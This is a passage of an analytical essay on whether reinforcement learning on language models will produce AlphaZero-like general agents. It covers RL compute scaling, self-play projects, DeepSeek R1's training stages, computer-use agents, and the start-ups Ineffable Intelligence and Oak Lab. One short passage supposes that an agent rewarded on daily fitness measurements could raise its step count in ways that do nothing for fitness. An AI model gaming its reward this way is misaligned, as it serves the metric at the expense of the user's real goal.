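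Much of the dispute depends on how rare a strategy has to be before it counts as new. Suppose a base model would find a strategy once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises that to once in 100. With 1,024 attempts, the base model has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and the trained model is almost certain to. Measured by pass@1,024, the model has gained a new ability, but in the theory of Cheng and colleagues it has only changed its preferences. AlphaGo Zero's training could be described in the same way, since its random starting network gave every legal move some probability. Changing preferences can therefore improve a system greatly. For language models, though, there is evidence that training often stops exploring too early and loses some useful strategies as it strengthens others.

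### How gains grow with compute

Reinforcement learning had never had anything like the scaling laws that made pretraining predictable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They found that a model's success rate R usually followed an S-shaped curve as training compute C increased:

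R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling that training approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 91 per cent of the possible gain at ten times M, and another tenfold increase in compute raises this only to 99 per cent.

The researchers combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. They skipped questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because the model learns nothing from them in GRPO-style training. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Many choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. Doing the network's final calculations with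 greater numerical precision raised it from 52 to 61 per cent.

The ceiling applies only to one model, one method and one set of problems. A larger model had a higher ceiling, which again suggests that pretraining determines much of what reinforcement learning can achieve. The curve also describes performance on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, so it cannot show whether skill in mathematics will carry over to, say, negotiation.

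In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare two ways of using more computing power: training a model longer by reinforcement learning, or letting it reason longer about each question. Ord found that 10,000 times more training typically brought the same improvement as 100 times more reasoning, so each tenfold increase in training matches roughly a threefold increase in reasoning. Laboratories could at first increase training by such large factors only because they started with so little reinforcement learning.

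Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the compute for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ten times more would be 37.5 per cent, and another tenfold increase would use nearly four times as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI had already increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that if such jumps continued every few months, reinforcement learning would use most of the available training compute within perhaps a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

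In another essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that most of the recent improvement came from longer thinking. But it is hard to separate the contribution of longer thinking from that of reinforcement learning, because longer thinking helps much more after a model has learned to use it. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4o and R1, which had learned to use longer thinking through reinforcement learning, on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 wrote about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 62 per cent, while GPT-4o wrote about 700 and solved 25 per cent. Letting GPT-4o answer 16 times and choosing the most common answer barely helped, even though it then used more tokens than R1.

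### Self-play with language models

R1-Zero still needed people to write problems and supply the right answers. *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 project led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had the model invent its own. One language model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes short programs and inputs, and a Python interpreter runs them to find the outputs. As the solver, it sees two of the three (program, input and output) and has to work out the missing one. If the solver succeeds with an average rate s, the proposer's reward is

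1 − s, or 0 if the solver never succeeds

A task that the solver gets right one time in four gives the proposer a reward of 0.75, while an impossible or trivial task gives it nothing. This trains the proposer to set tasks of the right difficulty, which self-play provides automatically in Go. A coding model with 7 billion parameters improved by about 15 points on mathematics tests after this training, although all its practice tasks involved programs.

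In SPIRAL, another project from 2025, a language model played copies of itself at tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. After practising only Kuhn poker, a model with 4 billion parameters did nearly 9 per cent better on mathematics tests. The researchers thought it had carried over habits such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

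Ilya Sutskever had hoped for this kind of transfer in 2018, when the best example was a simulated wrestler that kept its balance. But both projects started with models that had already learned mathematics from human text, so self-play may have taught them mainly to apply that knowledge more carefully. Both also relied on exact checks, provided by a Python interpreter in one case and the rules of a game in the other. Their improvements were much smaller than AlphaZero's, and their training was much shorter.

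### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning is only one stage in training a modern assistant, and DeepSeek's paper is unusual in reporting what each stage contributed. DeepSeek turned R1-Zero's method into a usable product by alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the first round of reinforcement learning used only rewards based on fixed rules, while the second added models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. The table gives R1's percentage scores after each stage.

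| Stage | AIME 2024 | Editing code | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 6.7 | 71.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 25.6 | 72.0 |
| Imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 44.8 | 78.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks | 79.8 | 53.3 | 83.3 |

The second imitation stage improved code editing by 19 points, as much as the reinforcement learning before it. Many of the examples in the second stage were the best answers from the previous stage's model, so part of that gain also came from reinforcement learning. This makes the two methods' contributions difficult to separate, even with results available for every stage.

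Agents have become much better at using computers since 2023, when one based on GPT-4 completed 14 per cent of the tasks in WebArena, a set of realistic websites on which people completed 78 per cent. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, completed 58 per cent. It worked from images of the screen, as OpenAI had intended its Universe agents to do. OpenAI said that Operator combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. In March 2026 the company reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test that uses ordinary desktop programs, slightly more than the 72 per cent that people completed. Reinforcement learning clearly contributed to these gains, but OpenAI did not publish a version of either agent without it.

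Reinforcement learning was at first poorly suited to long software tasks. In a test based on real software projects, R1 fixed 49 per cent of the problems and DeepSeek-V3 fixed 42 per cent. Guo and colleagues had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because each attempt took so long to test. Less than a year later, progress was much faster. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, an "inflection point" after which much harder coding problems became possible. By September, coding agents had changed the daily work of OpenAI's own researchers, according to a company report that Willison (2026) summarized.

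AI also made great progress in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Outsiders cannot tell how much of this progress came from reinforcement learning rather than better pretraining, longer thinking or the models' tools, because laboratories have said too little about how they train their strongest models.

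OpenAI's accounts of its own research are the most detailed descriptions of what agents could do by late 2026. Kahn (2026) reported on the first in September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. A second, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

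Success varied widely by type of work. In the same November report, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

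## What the record implies for the argument made today

The usual case for expecting reinforcement learning to repeat AlphaZero's success runs as follows:

1. AlphaZero became better than any person once it learned from its own games instead of from human ones.
2. Language models now also learn from their own attempts.
3. Language models will therefore soon be better than people in most fields.

The conclusion follows only if most fields resemble Go in whatever made self-play work there. The history is also slightly wrong. Earlier versions of the program, including AlphaGo Master, learned first from human games and then surpassed the best players by improving through trial and error. This helps today's argument, since a language model's training is closer to AlphaGo Master's than to AlphaZero's.

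### The Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton make a more careful version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). David Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. They think that learning from human text can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman in important fields. Laboratories have used up or will soon use up most of the text that could improve a strong model, and no text contains a theorem that nobody has discovered. But an agent's own experience keeps growing and becomes more advanced as the agent improves.

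One of the main examples in the argument made today is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more by trial and error. Because AlphaProof had human proofs to start from and a program that could check every proof, it is not evidence about fields that lack either.

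Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously for months or years, and to act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as conversation. The agents would plan with a model that predicts the effects of their actions, and their reward would come from measured consequences instead of someone's opinion of an answer. For a cake recipe, the reward could come from people reporting how the cake tasted, since an expert who only reads the recipe may reject a good idea.

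The world offers plenty of measurements, but someone has to decide which ones matter. Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network do this:

reward = f(measurements, user's goal; φ)

where φ stands for the network's parameters. The agent learns to maximize the reward, while a second process adjusts φ to make the user more satisfied. For a user who wants to get fitter, f might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.

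If the agent receives these measurements daily but the user reports satisfaction once a month, the agent could learn between reports to increase the step count in ways that do nothing for fitness, much as the simulated arm in Irpan's essay learned to tip its Lego block. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct many such mistakes gradually, but they acknowledge that it cannot guarantee the right goal.

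They also point out that real experience takes time. A drug trial, for example, can't be finished overnight. They say this could slow AI that improves itself, but it also weakens the comparison with AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, in about 196 rounds of 25,000. The table shows how long the same amount of practice would take if each attempt took longer. The last column assumes that enough copies of the agent work in parallel to finish each round in the time of one attempt, and that each round has to wait for the previous round's results.

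| Length of one attempt | 4.9 million attempts, one after another | 196 rounds, with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9 years | 3 hours |
| 1 hour | 560 years | 8 days |
| 1 day | 13,400 years | 6 months |
| 1 month | 408,000 years | 16 years |

A pretrained model might need far fewer rounds, and a good value function lets an agent learn before an attempt ends, as OpenAI Five did. But more computers cannot shorten the wait for a result that takes a month. Coding and mathematics mostly belong in the top two rows, while medicine, management and much of experimental science belong in the bottom row or below it.

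Ilya Sutskever, once the leading advocate of self-play, has doubts about how well current training generalizes. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview*, he was puzzled that language models did so well on benchmarks but badly in practical use, and he speculated that reinforcement learning might be part of the cause. Agents have become much more useful since then, so the complaint about practical use is out of date. The concern about generalization still has some support, because the model that Yue and colleagues trained improved much more on the problems it was trained on than on new ones.

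### Missing priors

Whether the record of 2017 to 2022 should lower expectations today depends on why reinforcement learning failed to produce general agents. Shunyu Yao argues that the agents lacked prior knowledge. AlphaStar and VPT are strong evidence for this, since both methods did very badly when the agent had to learn without human play. XLand's agents and DreamerV3 learned from scratch, but in simulated worlds whose designers had made sure that agents could reach the rewards.

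If missing priors were the main problem, reinforcement learning should work on a language model wherever the model already succeeds occasionally, and fail where it never does. DeepSeek's results fit this prediction well, because its large base model improved greatly at mathematics and the two smaller ones it tried first did not. Agents that use computers also fit the prediction, since they now complete the kind of web task that the agents in World of Bits failed at.

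But a prior only makes success more common, and training still needs a way to recognize success. A language model can write a plausible plan for entering the Brazilian shoe market, and probably a good one now and then. A company might need two years to find out whether the plan it tried was good, and even then it would not know how the others would have turned out.

### Too few environments and rewards

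Silver and Sutton's own explanation is that reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. Several results from the period support this. Most of the browser games in OpenAI's Universe had no reward function. Agents needed thousands of practice levels before they could reliably handle new levels. XLand, which had a huge variety of automatically scored games, produced the broadest transfer.

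On this account, language models should improve fastest in subjects for which companies can produce many automatically checked tasks. R1-Zero gained 62 points in competition mathematics and almost nothing in reading comprehension, although its base model already read well and so had less room to improve. OpenAI's o1 improved far more in physics than in biology. OpenAI's later results on research work fit the prediction less well, because its agents completed only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models, even though programmers can test code. OpenAI did not report how much it had trained the agents on each kind of task, so the low completion rate could be due to difficulty, lack of practice or expensive tests.

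Laboratories can build more environments, but Sutton doubts that this will be enough. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with him and Javed, his former student and co-founder, Sutton called synthetic data (program-generated training data) "a big mistake" because any simulation is tiny compared with the world. He said he could not learn from any simulation what the investors interviewing him were thinking.

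Sonya Huang, one of those investors, suggested that a laboratory could measure which synthetic data improved its model. Javed asked who would generate the data if all the laboratories' engineers went on vacation. He said experts would first have to work out what to simulate for a drone that navigates by echolocation. Huang mentioned self-driving cars that companies had trained mainly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams had built those simulations and presumably corrected them repeatedly after finding errors on real roads. He wants agents to do this work themselves by learning a model of the world and correcting it when its predictions fail.

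The Absolute Zero project partly answers Javed's question about the vacation, because its model generated its own problems without engineers choosing the data. But all the problems were about short programs. Javed's objection is much stronger for drones than for mathematics, where a short program can provide endless problems with exactly correct answers.

### Too little computing power, or too little patience

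Dota 2 is the best evidence that earlier projects needed only more computing power, since an existing algorithm was enough once OpenAI scaled it up. But more computing power barely helps an agent that almost never earns a reward, like the one in the flight-booking example. AlphaGo Zero also used about half as much computation as GPT-3 and learned only one game.

Khatri and colleagues found that when language models were trained with reinforcement learning, performance in each run approached a ceiling. The ceiling was higher for larger models and also depended on the training method. More computing power brings a model closer to its ceiling, but raising the ceiling takes a better starting model or a better method. This suggests that computing power was not the only obstacle for earlier reinforcement learning.

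Laboratories may also have given up too soon. Sutton complained in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* that the field is "subject to bandwagons and fashions", and Silver and Sutton write that researchers largely discarded learning from experience once human data gave them more general agents. OpenAI closed its robotics team while its results were still improving. DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft in 2023, after three years of contests that allowed agents much less practice had failed to produce one that could.

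Impatience cannot be the whole explanation, because World of Bits failed before there was a better method to switch to. Learning from scratch might have worked with another ten years of effort, but that would not show whether reinforcement learning on language models will succeed or stall. Only a large new attempt without human data would test the impatience explanation.

### Models that stop learning

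Sutton also sees a problem with the learning algorithms themselves. He starts from what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore only approximate the world. Its approximation has to suit the part of the world it is in, and has to change when the agent moves on or the world changes. Companies fix a language model's parameters after training and before release, so the model cannot change this way.

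Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to do it by watching their feet. OpenAI's robot hand could not retrain itself, and its 2018 policy did much worse on the 2019 equipment.

A result from the Dota project may also support Sutton. OpenAI Five, which had trained while the game and its own network kept changing, lost almost every game to a network that OpenAI trained from scratch on the final version. Sutton's group has found that ordinary neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn when their tasks keep changing. Its remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few of the network's least useful units with new random ones. OpenAI did not test whether a loss of learning ability had held back its older network, which had also used less well-tuned settings for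 much of its training.

Sutton and Javed do not insist that agents learn from scratch. Javed told Sequoia Capital that companies could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that his only big disagreement was with stopping learning afterwards. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones, so they would not need to be retrained from the internet.

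If he is right, today's models should struggle with jobs that people learn gradually, however much reinforcement learning they receive before release. The evidence so far is mixed. A model with fixed parameters can still use whatever is in its input, including notes from earlier work. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a whole system can learn continually without a model that constantly changes. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours between March and October 2026, but tasks that short are a poor test of whether an agent can learn a job over several months.

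Some companies already update their models after release. Javed accepts that the autocomplete model in Cursor, a programming tool, is an example of continual learning, but he considers the method inefficient. As he understands it, the company collects data from thousands of users and makes one update for all of them, so users can't teach their own copy something specific.

Another of Sutton's claims, that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own output, looks weaker. He made it in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Four months later OpenAI published a model's solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Sutton's claim is wrong in general, though it may still hold in fields where nobody can evaluate an idea as reliably as mathematicians can check a proof.

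### Reasoning from one failed forecast

A sceptic can argue that today's enthusiasts are repeating a mistake from 2017, when researchers saw superhuman scores in tasks that a computer could check and expected the ability to spread to other tasks. Miles Brundage's forecasts are a small example, since he was right about Atari scores and wrong about transfer. Today's strongest results are again in checkable tasks, so the sceptic expects the ability to spread less than enthusiasts think.

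The comparison leaves out pretraining. In 2017 reinforcement learning had to provide an agent's breadth as well as its skill, and an agent that learned only Go could do nothing else. Pretraining now provides the breadth. Even if training on mathematics improved nothing but mathematics, the model could still write emails and read contracts about as well as before. There is also some evidence of transfer, such as Absolute Zero's improvement in mathematics after practising only on programs. The sceptic's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that models will soon be superhuman in most fields than against the claim that they will be useful in most fields.

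Enthusiasts reply that the obstacle in 2017 was that agents lacked prior knowledge, which language models now have. Irpan and Kurenkov had both recommended better starting knowledge in 2018, so this reply is more than hindsight. It also correctly identifies what changed between World of Bits and the web agents of 2025. But it addresses only one of the differences between Go and other activities.

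A negotiator, for example, may need months to learn whether a deal was good, and the result depends on people whom no simulator reproduces accurately. Practising against copies of itself could teach an agent habits that fail with people, as it did with DORA in Diplomacy. In such fields the enthusiasts also have to show that rewards of the kind Silver and Sutton propose will work, which a better prior does not establish.

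Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much the old failure should count. Let E be the failure of reinforcement learning to produce general agents by 2022. Then

new odds = old odds × P(E if today's argument is right) / P(E if it is wrong)

Suppose two people each give today's argument a 50 per cent chance of being right before they consider the record. The first thinks missing priors would probably have caused the failure in any case. She puts the probability of the failure at 80 per cent if the argument is right and 95 per cent if it is wrong, so her estimate falls to 46 per cent. The second thinks a method with so much potential should have achieved more by 2022. He puts the same probabilities at 40 and 90 per cent, so his estimate falls to 31 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that the same record can justify almost no change or a fairly large one, depending on which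 explanation a person believes.

The failures in robotics, Minecraft and web navigation were also not independent tests. The projects used similar algorithms and hardware, and the same few laboratories often ran them, so the failures count as closer to one episode than to a dozen.

Sceptics also made mistakes in the same years. Rodney Brooks dismissed GPT-3, and Irpan thought giving such a model agency would be far harder than it sounded. Anyone who decided after AlphaGo Zero to distrust excitement in general would have been badly wrong about language models.

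### The wrong route and the date

The optimists of 2017 and 2018 were wrong about the method, because self-play in games did not lead to general agents. But someone who had predicted only that capable general agents would exist within ten years would have been right. By 2026 a single language model could write software, operate a desktop computer and work on research mathematics.

Robin Hanson, by contrast, correctly doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool anyone would need, but he also thought that human-level AI might take centuries, which now looks far too long. The researchers who answered the 2016 and 2022 surveys were also slow to expect change.

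Doubts about reinforcement learning therefore do not by themselves justify a forecast of slow progress. If the current training reaches its limits, laboratories may find another method, as they did in 2020, but they may not be so lucky again. In 2017 the internet already contained a huge store of human knowledge that nobody had yet used for this kind of training, and Silver and Sutton base their case on the claim that this store is running out.

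Fast progress would not prove today's argument right, because outsiders cannot tell how much of that progress comes from reinforcement learning. A forecast that "models will be superhuman at most office work by 2030" could come true even if the comparison with AlphaZero is wrong.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, in London, to try learning without human data on a large scale. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first funding round, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). In September it added six people with the title of cofounder. Four came from DeepMind, and three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, including Junhyuk Oh, who now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable.

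The company's stated method goes further than *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which aimed to combine an agent's ability to discover things with the breadth that human data had provided. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a "superlearner" with no pretraining and nothing to imitate, so it would not have the human games that AlphaStar depended on. It would learn everything from basic movement to science in "a world built to teach it", and might rediscover language and mathematics.

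Huang and Lin work for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the investment, and their case relies heavily on Go. They write that removing human pretraining raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and training method than the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same algorithm and started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, and

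Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(89 / 11) ≈ 363

so learning without human games probably accounts for no more than about a quarter of the gain of 1,300 points or more. Even that figure includes the effect of Master's hand-designed features.

Ineffable has plenty of computing power for the attempt. In June, when it had no product, it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Huang and Lin write that Silver "is proving" that agents can develop non-human strategies from an environment alone, but they cite no experiment by the company.

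Sutskever may have returned to self-play too. *An observation on self-play*, a forum post, contains this guess, based on very thin evidence: a slide about human evolution in his 2024 conference talk resembled one from his 2017 talk on self-play.

### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Sutton's announcement called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed a thorough reworking. A year earlier, he and Silver had written that existing technology was already a powerful enough foundation, given "appropriately chosen algorithms". The two statements are compatible only if most of those algorithms still had to be invented.

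Oak Lab eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan while it acts, using 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. In November Javed announced an investment by Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners. The investors did not disclose the amount, according to *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital, and Amplify* (2026).

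Sutton had described a design called OaK the year before, which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarizes. All its parts learn continuously. Each parameter has its own step size, which the system also learns, so that some parts of the network can change quickly while others stay stable. The agent also builds its own higher-level concepts in five steps:

1. It constructs a feature, such as "the cup is in my hand".
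2. It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
3. It learns a way of acting that achieves this.
4. It learns to predict what will happen, and how long it will take, if it acts that way.
5. It plans with these predictions, and can consider "pick up the cup, then fill it" without considering every movement of its fingers.

Many researchers expected OpenAI Five to need something of this kind, but it did not. A robot or an assistant that works for years may benefit more from it, because such a system cannot practise every new task from scratch.

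The two companies disagree about simulation. Ineffable plans to build a world for its agent to learn in, while Sutton and Javed think any world people build will be too small. Their results could therefore help distinguish between the rival explanations, although a failure would be weaker evidence than a success because start-ups fail for many reasons.

| Possible result | Explanation it would strengthen | Explanation it would weaken |
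|---|---|---|
| Ineffable's agent, with no human data, learns to do useful work outside its training world | Too little computing power, or laboratories leaving too early | Missing priors |
| The agent masters its training world but cannot use its skills elsewhere | Missing priors, or too few environments | Laboratories leaving too early |
| Oak Lab's agent learns a job over months and overtakes a model with fixed parameters that began with the same skills | Algorithms that cannot keep learning | Missing priors as a complete explanation |
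| Models with fixed parameters and good notes learn such jobs just as well | Missing priors, or too few environments | Algorithms that cannot keep learning |
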